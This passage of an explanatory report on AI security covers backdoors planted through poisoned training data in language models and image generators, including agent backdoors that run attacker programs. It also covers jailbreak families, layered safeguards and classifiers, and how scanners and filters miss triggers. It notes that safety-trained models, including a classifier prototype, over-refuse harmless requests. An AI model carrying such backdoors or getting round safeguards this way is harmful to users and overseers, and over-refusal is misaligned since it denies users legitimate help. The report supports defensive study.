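The number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant from the smallest model to the largest, so collecting more clean text did not protect the model. If success had depended on the percentage of training documents that were poisoned, the attacker would have needed about 5,400 to poison the largest model as heavily as the smallest. Collecting more text also gives an attacker more places to plant poison.

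Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

The only backdoor that the team planted with 250 documents during pre-training made models produce gibberish, so these experiments do not show that 250 web pages can make a commercial chatbot dangerous. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write insecure code or bypass safeguards, and that the pattern may not hold for larger models. The team also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives safety training.

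### Whether backdoors survive later training

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues made a partly trained Pythia model switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training it on clean text. The backdoor slowly faded, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. Microsoft cites earlier work in which Anthropic fine-tuned backdoors into models and several kinds of safety training failed to remove them.

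Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tracked a more dangerous backdoor from pre-training to the finished product. The backdoor was an instruction to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 per cent of them poisoned, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer.

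When the trigger was ordinary text that could already be on the victim's computer, the largest model issued the malicious command for 92.7 per cent of test prompts, the middle model for 51.9 per cent and the smallest for 13.1 per cent. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in the agent's input, the largest model issued the command for 10.5 per cent. Without a trigger, the models almost never issued the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary tests.

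These figures count a prompt if at least one of 32 attempts succeeded, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. The attack used about 500,000 poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, the rare trigger worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts, in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore does not apply to this kind of attack.

In these experiments, larger models retained more of the poison's effect. Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they poisoned models to prefer one company to its rival, such as Citroën to Renault. Before fine-tuning, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the training data raised the preference by about 19 percentage points in both their smallest model, with 65 million weights, and their largest, with 1.3 billion. After clean fine-tuning, 7.4 points remained in the smallest and 2.6 in the largest.

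The two findings may be compatible. A preference between companies affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes directly. A backdoor stays inactive unless its trigger appears, and clean data rarely contain the trigger. Neither team tested this explanation, and commercial models are far larger than any of the models in these studies.

### Poisoned captions and text encoders

An attacker can poison an image generator with mismatched pairs of pictures and captions. If enough pictures with the caption "dog" show cats, the model will draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

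The buyer of an expired domain can create such pairs without writing any captions, by choosing addresses whose existing captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this by replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025 per cent) in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a version of CLIP on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60 per cent of cases. In a second test, it made Stable Diffusion's safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90 per cent of the time. The team did not train an image generator on the poisoned data.

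An attacker can also put a backdoor in the text encoder without changing the denoiser, as Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting showed in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022). They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion's encoder so that one unusual character, such as a non-Latin letter that looks like a Latin one, made it encode a hidden prompt instead of the user's. The denoiser then generated an image from the hidden prompt. Prompts without the character still produced normal images. Because many generators use the same few public encoders, one tampered copy could affect several products.

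Checking prompts for triggers has had little success. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) tested prompt scanners on backdoored models that generate both text and images. A gibberish detector flagged 70 per cent of prompts with look-alike characters, but the scanners caught almost no prompts that used an inserted word as the trigger.

### Poisoning as protection for artists

Some artists poison their own pictures to discourage developers from training on them without permission. Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago developed two free tools, Glaze and Nightshade, that alter a picture in ways people barely notice. Glaze shifts a model's internal representation of the picture towards another style, so that a model fine-tuned on the artist's work learns to imitate the wrong style. Nightshade shifts the representation towards another subject. A picture of a dog may still look like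 a dog to people but resemble a cat to the model, which makes an accurate caption effectively false.

In the developers' tests, Glaze disrupted imitation in more than 92 per cent of cases. Fewer than 100 Nightshade pictures could corrupt Stable Diffusion XL's response to a chosen prompt, because even a huge training set has relatively few pictures of any one subject.

Other researchers soon found ways to undo the changes. Hönig, Rando and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) that simple processing, such as enlarging a picture with upscaling software, greatly weakened the protection from Glaze and similar tools. In 2025, another team presented LightShed, which detected pictures altered with Nightshade with 99.98 per cent accuracy and could remove the protection. Artists cannot update pictures that a developer has already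 downloaded, so the protection also has to withstand removal methods developed later.

### What hashes and filters miss

Checking pictures against their original hashes prevents the attack through expired domains, but it also rejects many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues checked CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million pictures from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Resizing or recompressing a picture changes its hash, so a strict check would have discarded 62 per cent of the pictures still available. Another kind of hash ignores small changes, but attackers can design pictures to defeat it.

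A matching hash also proves only that a file has not changed since the maintainer recorded the hash, so it does not help if the file was already malicious. Developers then depend on filters, which mostly judge the quality of whole pages. In simulations by Graf and colleagues, these filters let through 5.5 per cent of pages with planted comments and 7.2 per cent of pages with their original comments, so they did little to distinguish poisoned pages from the rest.

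Some developers have a model rewrite their training text. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. They suggest tracking where each passage came from, so that developers can remove reader comments or filter them more strictly. A filter would have to be very accurate to stop a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of documents. For example, if an attacker plants 2,500 documents and the filter catches 90 per cent of them, 250 remain.

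### Why adding clean data can backfire

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that mixing poisoned data with plenty of clean data, which seems a sensible precaution, can create a backdoor that the poisoned data would not have produced alone.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had shown that such data can pass a trait to another copy of the same model. A fresh copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. The researchers then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the ordinary model had written for other users. This copy answered in German for 72 per cent of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others. Training for just as long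 on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned data, the name always appears together with the number task, so the model could associate German with either. It favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and the task is absent from ordinary questions. The clean lists show the same task without the German influence, so the model associates German with the name instead. The team expressed this in a simple formula:

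L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + q·K))

L is the strength of the trait when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. P and K are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the team's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean lists (q = 1) raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated data instead (q = 0) leaves it at 0.03.

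The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating, each with a system prompt that asked for cheating. Under that prompt, 6.7 per cent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before fine-tuning. When four fifths of the examples were clean, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent.

The language-model experiments involved only fine-tuning two small models, and one of them learned the German backdoor without clean data, given enough poisoned data. They still show how a common kind of check can fail. A developer who tests a batch of outside data by training on it alone may find nothing wrong, then create a backdoor by mixing it with similar clean data.

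### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Defenders can also search the model itself for triggers. Backdoored models tend to memorize and reproduce the examples that poisoned them, including the trigger, so Microsoft's scanner extracts memorized text and tests fragments of it as possible triggers. It looks for fragments that dominate the model's attention and make its output much less varied. An approximate version of the trigger is often enough.

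According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The clean sample is small, so even a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would raise no false alarms on it about a quarter of the time.

The scanner needs the model's weights, and Microsoft warns that it works less well when the backdoor's output varies. Triggers that are not fixed phrases may also be hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responded to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor.

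Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched model weights for the trigger without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. It was less reliable against an adaptive attack, in which training penalized the pattern the method looks for. In eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the network but not overall.

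For image generators, *TokenScanner* (2026) searches adapters for triggers. It caught 96.6 per cent of backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged 11 per cent of clean ones. If 1 adapter in 100 had a backdoor, only about 8 per cent of the scanner's warnings would be correct. The scanner also lists likely triggers, and the true one was among its top five in 99.4 per cent of cases, so a user could check a warning by trying them.

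For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, since the backdoor does its damage through a command whatever the trigger is.

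## Harmful requests to chatbots and the safeguards against them

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as reciting a copyrighted novel or explaining how to make a weapon. Anyone who can send a chatbot a message can attempt one, whereas planting a backdoor requires some influence over the model's training. Developers have put most of their effort into blocking help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Experts now need hours instead of minutes to get past the best safeguards in these areas, but some companies' models are still easy to jailbreak.

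### Why trained refusal is incomplete

Developers use comparisons of answers to train models to be helpful, and they train refusal the same way, usually marking a refusal as the preferred answer to a harmful request. For Llama 2, Meta also collected prompts that attackers might use and trained the model to imitate safe answers, according to *SG-Bench* (2024). A model trained this way tends to refuse requests like those in its training examples, but it does not check each request against a fixed rule.

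*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations, which researchers still use, for why models trained to refuse harmful requests sometimes comply. One is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following harmless instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that these aims conflict. For example, claiming that the answer is for teaching makes a harmful request look more like one that deserves help.

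Giving safety more weight doesn't remove the conflict between safety and helpfulness. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) explains that the usual training method reduces judgements about helpfulness and harm to a single score, so improving a model on one can make it worse on the other. Models given a lot of safety feedback start to refuse harmless questions too.

The other explanation is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers many languages, formats and codes, while safety training covers far fewer. A model may therefore be able to process a harmful request in a form that it was never trained to refuse.

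Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, groups the known jailbreaks into broad families, including these:

- Role-play gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which the harmful request seems to belong.
- Unusual encodings express the request in a form that safety training hardly covered, such as a cipher or a rare language.
- Gradual escalation begins with harmless questions and approaches the harmful one over several turns.
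- Automated search uses software to generate and test large numbers of prompts.

Attackers can also combine techniques. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid combinations, far too many for safety training to include. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) proposes that a combination can succeed even if the model resists each technique on its own, because the combination is unlike anything in its safety training.

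### What each layer of defence can catch

Companies therefore use several safeguards, which examine different things and fail in different ways. Refusal training teaches the chatbot itself to decline harmful requests, based on everything in the current conversation. It needs no additional model, and its main drawback is that the chatbot also refuses some harmless requests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that new training methods raised the refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. About one attempt in 12 still got past the refusal training. If a model's weights are public, basic techniques can remove its refusals cheaply, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which summarizes two years of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

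Instruction priority is a model's learned preference for the developer's system prompt over the user's messages. It depends on where each piece of text came from and needs no additional model. But API users can often write the system prompt, which puts an attacker in the most trusted position. Some techniques that Timm and colleagues collected work through the system prompt, invented earlier turns of the conversation, or tool results.

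Input and output filters can be classifiers, which block any request or answer that scores above a threshold. An attacker has to get past the classifier as well as the chatbot. Each check takes computing power, and a low threshold blocks many harmless requests. Developers often train a classifier for one subject, such as biological weapons, so it doesn't block harmful requests or answers on other subjects. A classifier is usually smaller than the chatbot it protects, and the UK AI Security Institute warns that an attacker might use a language or code that only the chatbot can interpret.

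In account-level monitoring, a company looks for patterns across a user's conversations, often after they have ended. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes an attack in which software sent a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions it had refused to give. Monitoring can pick up a burst of activity like this even if no single message looks suspicious. The company can then ban or restrict the account. According to *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high-risk.

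Monitoring reduces users' privacy because the company needs a record of what people asked. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a planned alternative for business customers, which would keep the records in storage that the customer controls. Monitoring may also detect a harmful request only after the user has the answer. Timm and colleagues point out that if one company stops an attacker, the attacker can look for another company's model with weaker safeguards.

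### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports detailed tests of Anthropic's classifiers and explains how the team created their training data. The team began with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry but not help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote requests and answers for every category. The team used software to translate and reword these examples and to add known jailbreak techniques. They also included harmless text from contractors to reduce false alarms. To cover a new threat, developers can change the rules and generate new training data.

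One classifier checks the user's message, and a second checks the answer while the chatbot is writing it. After every token, the second classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if the estimate is too high.

Sharma and colleagues were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work on most of the harmful requests in a subject, because making a weapon involves many steps and an amateur would need reliable, detailed help with most of them. The team invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a technique that got it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part. The team told them how the system was built and let them resubmit after learning which answers had counted. The team estimated from usage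 logs that participants spent about 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Anthropic paid out $95,000.

An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as much as an average answer from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. When the team required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports. One report that seemed to break the system completely had exploited a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

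The prototype refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it far too strict for real use. The team then built chemical weapons classifiers that needed less computing power, with a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. It tested them on 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques missing from the training data. The share of attempts that succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86 per cent without classifiers to less than 5 per cent with them. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7 per cent to the computing power needed to run the model.

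The bounty programme and the later test therefore measured different systems. In the bounty programme, a prototype that was impractical as a product withstood thousands of hours of attack by people who could adapt to it. The later test was of a cheaper, practical version, and its jailbreak rate was low against a fixed set of automated attempts.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of safeguards on a sample of prompts from the bounty programme. A model without any safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them, and refusal training lowered this only to 14 per cent. An input classifier lowered it to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5 per cent. The rate without safeguards was low probably because participants had often changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers.

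### Checking the answer together with the question

Further testing exposed a weakness in having separate classifiers for questions and answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that some attackers spread a harmful request across a longer, harmless text, and the input classifier did not detect the request. Others got the chatbot to disguise its answer, which the output classifier could not interpret without the question.

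The team replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This worked better but cost 50 per cent more to run. To save money, they had a small classifier screen all the traffic and pass about 10 per cent of it to a larger one. Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check, not to a refusal.

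The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the chatbot's own internal activations:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations at the current token, and w and b are numbers set in training. The function σ converts the result into a probability. The chatbot already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For a chatbot with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

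If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the software combines their scores before the final conversion to a probability:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The combination is stronger than either part alone because the parts tend to make different mistakes. Combining two separate classifiers helped less because their mistakes were more similar.

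The table compares the four designs. A serious break is a technique that got a guarded model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Serious breaks found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
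| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no technique that got answers to all eight questions. The final version clearly uses less computing power, but the improvement in security is less certain. At the first design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 serious breaks in 198,000 attempts. If breaks occur independently, there was still about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The team also changed the questions and the rewards during the series of tests.

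Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent in the 2025 paper. But their own version of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073 per cent, so the new architecture explains little of the drop.

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

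### How much effort a jailbreak takes

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. By the time of its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they had found one for every system tested. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes on one model, using a technique that was already public. On another model, released six months later, it took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

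Safeguards have improved unevenly, even within a single model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. Some companies' latest models took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies, who leads the institute's testers, attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a science test explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attacks.

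The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in 2026 the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in its test. OpenAI updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card reports using more than 700,000 hours of graphics processor time, or about 80 years on one processor, to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The institute still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*. OpenAI says it reproduced and fixed the specific attacks the institute reported.

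In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI estimated the price of a jailbreak. They tested each model with 1,000 random combinations of their 67 techniques and 500 guided by experts. A combination counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five areas (cyberattacks and four kinds of weapon).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert-guided | Average cost of finding one at random |
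|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert-guided combinations worked on Grok 4.5. Two models resisted every attempt, so Timm and colleagues could estimate only a minimum cost for breaking them. They estimated that the most expensive model would cost more than a hundred times as much to break as the cheapest.

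The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with the institute's findings. FAR.AI used fixed prompts and excluded methods that adapt an attack to the model's responses, while the institute's experts develop new attacks for each system they test. OpenAI had also blocked the attacks that the institute reported before launch. A score of zero therefore means that a model resists common, publicly known techniques. Timm and colleagues present this as a minimum standard, which companies could meet with defences that their competitors already use.

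### How researchers score a jailbreak

All these success rates depend on someone deciding whether an answer is harmful. Early researchers often counted every answer that did not begin with a stock refusal as a success. This takes little effort, but it includes evasive and useless answers. Tests now involve thousands of answers, so most researchers have a language model do the scoring.

Mu compared six automatic scorers on two collections of answers that people had already labelled. JailbreakQR had 400 answers from four models, including refusals. JailMeter-Eva had 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, with no outright refusals, and people had judged 73 of them successful jailbreaks. Five of the scorers need a general language model as a judge, and Mu gave them all the same one so that differences between them would come from their methods. The sixth, HarmBench, uses its own classifier.

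JADES matched the human labels most closely on both collections. It divides a harmful request into smaller questions, scores how well the response answers each, and adds up the weighted scores. StrongReject came second; it first checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JailbreakBench, in which the judge gives a single overall verdict, did much worse.

Mu summarizes the results with the F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of reported successes that are real, with recall R, the share of real successes that the scorer finds:

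F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

JADES scored 92.5 per cent on JailbreakQR, compared with 89.8 for StrongReject, 88.5 for HarmBench and 81.2 for JailbreakBench. On the harder JailMeter-Eva, JADES scored 89.3 per cent, StrongReject 85.0 and JailbreakBench 69.6.

Accuracy hides much of this difference. JailbreakBench scored 85.5 per cent of the answers in JailMeter-Eva correctly, but a scorer that called every answer a failure would have been correct on about 78 per cent. About 30 of the roughly 85 successes that JailbreakBench reported were wrong, a precision of 64.7 per cent, compared with about 10 of roughly 77 for JADES.

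False positives matter most when a defence works well. On JailbreakQR, even JADES counted 5.8 per cent of failed attempts as successes. If a defence stopped 99 per cent of attacks, a scorer with that error rate would wrongly count about 5.7 per cent of all attempts as successes, so most of the measured successes would be false. A comparison between two strong defences could then reflect scoring errors more than any difference in security.

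Mu's ranking has limits. The same people built JADES and JailbreakQR, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success. However, JADES also came first on the collection from the people who built a rival scorer, JailMeter. Both collections are in English, and the answers come from older models. The human labels are also imperfect, since the three people who labelled JailbreakQR sometimes disagreed.

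In Anthropic's bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues scored each answer by how many points it shared with answers from an unguarded model. Many of the best reports used innocent-sounding versions of the questions or produced very long answers, which were likely to include some of the expected points by chance. The team believes that the scores greatly overstated how useful many of these answers were to an attacker.

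### How much a successful jailbreak helps an attacker

The UK AI Security Institute qualifies its measurements of jailbreaks by noting that a convincing answer may still be wrong or too difficult for a beginner to use. But there is evidence that chatbots can help people do dangerous things. In one of the institute's studies, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Their odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with leading AI models as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This comparison did not test whether they could carry out the procedure, which also takes equipment and practical skill.

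Some jailbreaks make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions while applying two attacks that disguise requests and answers. Its accuracy fell from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent with one attack and to 32.3 per cent with the other. But the loss varies, and attackers can look for techniques that reduce accuracy less. The UK AI Security Institute's universal jailbreaks produced answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

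Even partial protection may help if an attacker needs many correct answers. In a simple model of a process with N steps, Sharma and colleagues assume a 60 per cent chance of success at each step, because the most successful participant in their programme got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. The chance of getting detailed help with every step is then 0.6ᴺ, or about 0.6 per cent for ten steps. However, real steps are not independent and equally difficult, as the model assumes, and an attacker might fill some of the gaps from other sources.

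The most important question is how far a jailbroken model goes beyond those other sources. This question came up in June 2026, when Amazon researchers got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government responded on 12 June by imposing export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

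Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak gave access only to routine defensive work. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but other researchers can test it by giving those models the same task. The conclusion applies only to this jailbreak, and a broader one might expose abilities that weaker models lack.

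Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily others could find it. A technique that works every time could still rank low if older models give the same answers.

The UK AI Security Institute does not expect safeguards to prevent misuse permanently, because cheaper models are improving. It argues that safeguards on the most capable models delay dangerous uses and give defenders time to prepare, for example by fixing software vulnerabilities before attackers can find them with cheaper models.

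Safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic deliberately has its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a minor jailbreak exposes only those. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also interrupted more routine programming. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August led the system to divert about 85 per cent fewer biology questions to a less capable model. With Fable 5.1, the company reported 60 per cent fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because it had decided to let users search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop ways to exploit them.

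## Harmful images and the safeguards in image generators

A harmful picture can do damage as soon as other people see it, whereas instructions for making a weapon are dangerous only if they are accurate and someone can carry them out. Developers of image generators also have to decide which images to allow, since the same nude figure may be abuse in one picture and ordinary art in another. The first public generators had few safeguards, and by 2023 researchers had measured the consequences.

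### How often early models produced unsafe pictures

In *Unsafe Diffusion*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2023) tested four open models: Stable Diffusion v1.4, Latent Diffusion, DALL·E mini and an open imitation of DALL·E 2. They classified unsafe pictures as sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. They then generated three pictures per model from each of 1,434 prompts, 17,208 in all.

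The team built its own classifier to count the unsafe pictures. Three of its members labelled 800 of the pictures by hand. They agreed only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team then used an unmodified CLIP model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and trained five small networks, one for each category, on the lists from 60 per cent of the labelled pictures.

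On the other 40 per cent, the classifier caught 78 per cent of the unsafe pictures, compared with 52 per cent for Stable Diffusion's built-in filter. Of the pictures the classifier flagged, 87 per cent were unsafe. The built-in filter's overall accuracy was 75 per cent, but about 73 per cent of the labelled pictures were safe, so a filter that approved everything would have been almost as accurate.

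| Source of prompts | Pictures | Prompts with toxic wording | Unsafe, all four models | Unsafe, Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on 4chan, a forum known for abuse | 6,000 | 100% | 15.83% | 18.13% |
| Lexica, a gallery of generated pictures | 4,848 | 1% | 27.72% | 39.27% |
| Template filled with unsafe phrases | 360 | 3% | 50.56% | 68.89% |
| Captions of everyday photographs | 6,000 | 0% | 0.50% | 0.27% |

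Overall, 14.56 per cent of the pictures were flagged as unsafe, but more than a third of all the pictures came from harmless captions. Excluding those, the rate was about 22 per cent. The researchers chose the other prompts to provoke unsafe pictures, so these rates describe deliberate misuse. About 30 of the pictures from harmless captions (0.5 per cent) were flagged, and only some of them were unsafe when the researchers checked.

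### Filtering the training data

A developer can run a classifier over the training pictures and discard those it flags, so the model learns from fewer unsafe examples. Qu and colleagues estimated that between 3.46 and 5.80 per cent of the four models' training pictures were unsafe, most of them political. These figures are rough, because at such low rates a few false alarms per hundred pictures would account for most of the total.

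Stability AI filtered adult content out of the training data for version 2 of Stable Diffusion. In the Saarland University dissertation *Emerging Data-Centric Risks Across the AI Lifecycle*, Wu (2025) tested whether later versions were safer by running 1,334 risky prompts through three versions, ten times each. The average share of unsafe pictures fell from 20.9 per cent in version 1.5 to 14.4 per cent in version 2.1 and 11.3 per cent in Stable Diffusion XL. Stable Diffusion XL's developers did not say how they had filtered its data.

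However, Wu counted unsafe pictures with Stable Diffusion's own filter, which detects only sexual content, so these figures can hardly reflect changes in anything else. Two of the researchers inspected pictures by eye and found that violent, disturbing, hateful and political pictures were about equally common in all three versions, so the improvement was mostly in nudity.

Despite filtering, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew nudes when a prompt named certain artists, sometimes even when the prompt asked for clothes. Stable Diffusion XL handled these prompts well, but for 19 of 21 prompts with openly sexual words, it produced safe pictures that only partly matched the request.

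The amount of unsafe training data also does not explain the differences between models. In the study by Qu and colleagues, DALL·E mini had the lowest share of hateful training images but produced the most hateful output. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but a cleaner dataset does not guarantee a safer model.

### Checking prompts

A prompt filter compares the request with a list of forbidden words or passes it to a classifier. Offensive wording is a poor guide to whether a prompt will produce an unsafe picture, because people can describe a disturbing scene in polite words. The table above shows that a filter that blocked toxic language would have stopped every 4chan prompt but let through nearly all the Lexica and template prompts, which produced unsafe pictures much more often than the 4chan prompts did.

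Filters that look for unsafe subjects work better, but attackers can search for wording that gets past a filter and still produces the unsafe image. Yang, Hui and colleagues automated this search in *SneakyPrompt* (2023). More than half of their attempts got past the safeguards of DALL·E 2, then OpenAI's public image generator.

### Steering the picture while it forms

Guidance, which strengthens the influence of the prompt, can also push a picture away from unwanted content. In *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022), Schramowski, Brack and colleagues had the denoiser make a third prediction at each step, for a text s that lists unsafe subjects:

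noise used = f(xₜ, t, ∅) + g · [ f(xₜ, t, c) − f(xₜ, t, ∅) − m · ( f(xₜ, t, s) − f(xₜ, t, ∅) ) ]

The first terms are ordinary guidance towards the prompt c. The last term subtracts the direction that leads to the unsafe subjects. The weight m is zero wherever the picture is not moving in that direction, so most harmless pictures change little.

On a collection of risky prompts, the strongest setting reduced the share of inappropriate pictures from 39 to 9 per cent. But the method works only if the denoiser detects that an inappropriate picture is forming. In *To Generate or Not?* (2023), Yimeng Zhang, Jia and colleagues used the model's weights to search for altered prompts that would defeat the method. The steered model produced nudity for 33 per cent of the 142 original nudity prompts and 82 per cent of the altered ones.

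### Concept erasure

Concept erasure changes an image generator's weights so that it no longer depicts a chosen subject, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the denoiser to satisfy

f_new(xₜ, t, c) = f(xₜ, t, ∅) − η · [ f(xₜ, t, c) − f(xₜ, t, ∅) ]

Here c is the name of the subject, f is the original denoiser and η sets the strength of the erasure. The term in brackets is the direction in which the name would normally move the picture. The new model learns to move the opposite way, so a prompt that names the subject moves the picture away from it. Unlike steering, erasure needs no extra step during generation, and nobody can switch it off with a setting.

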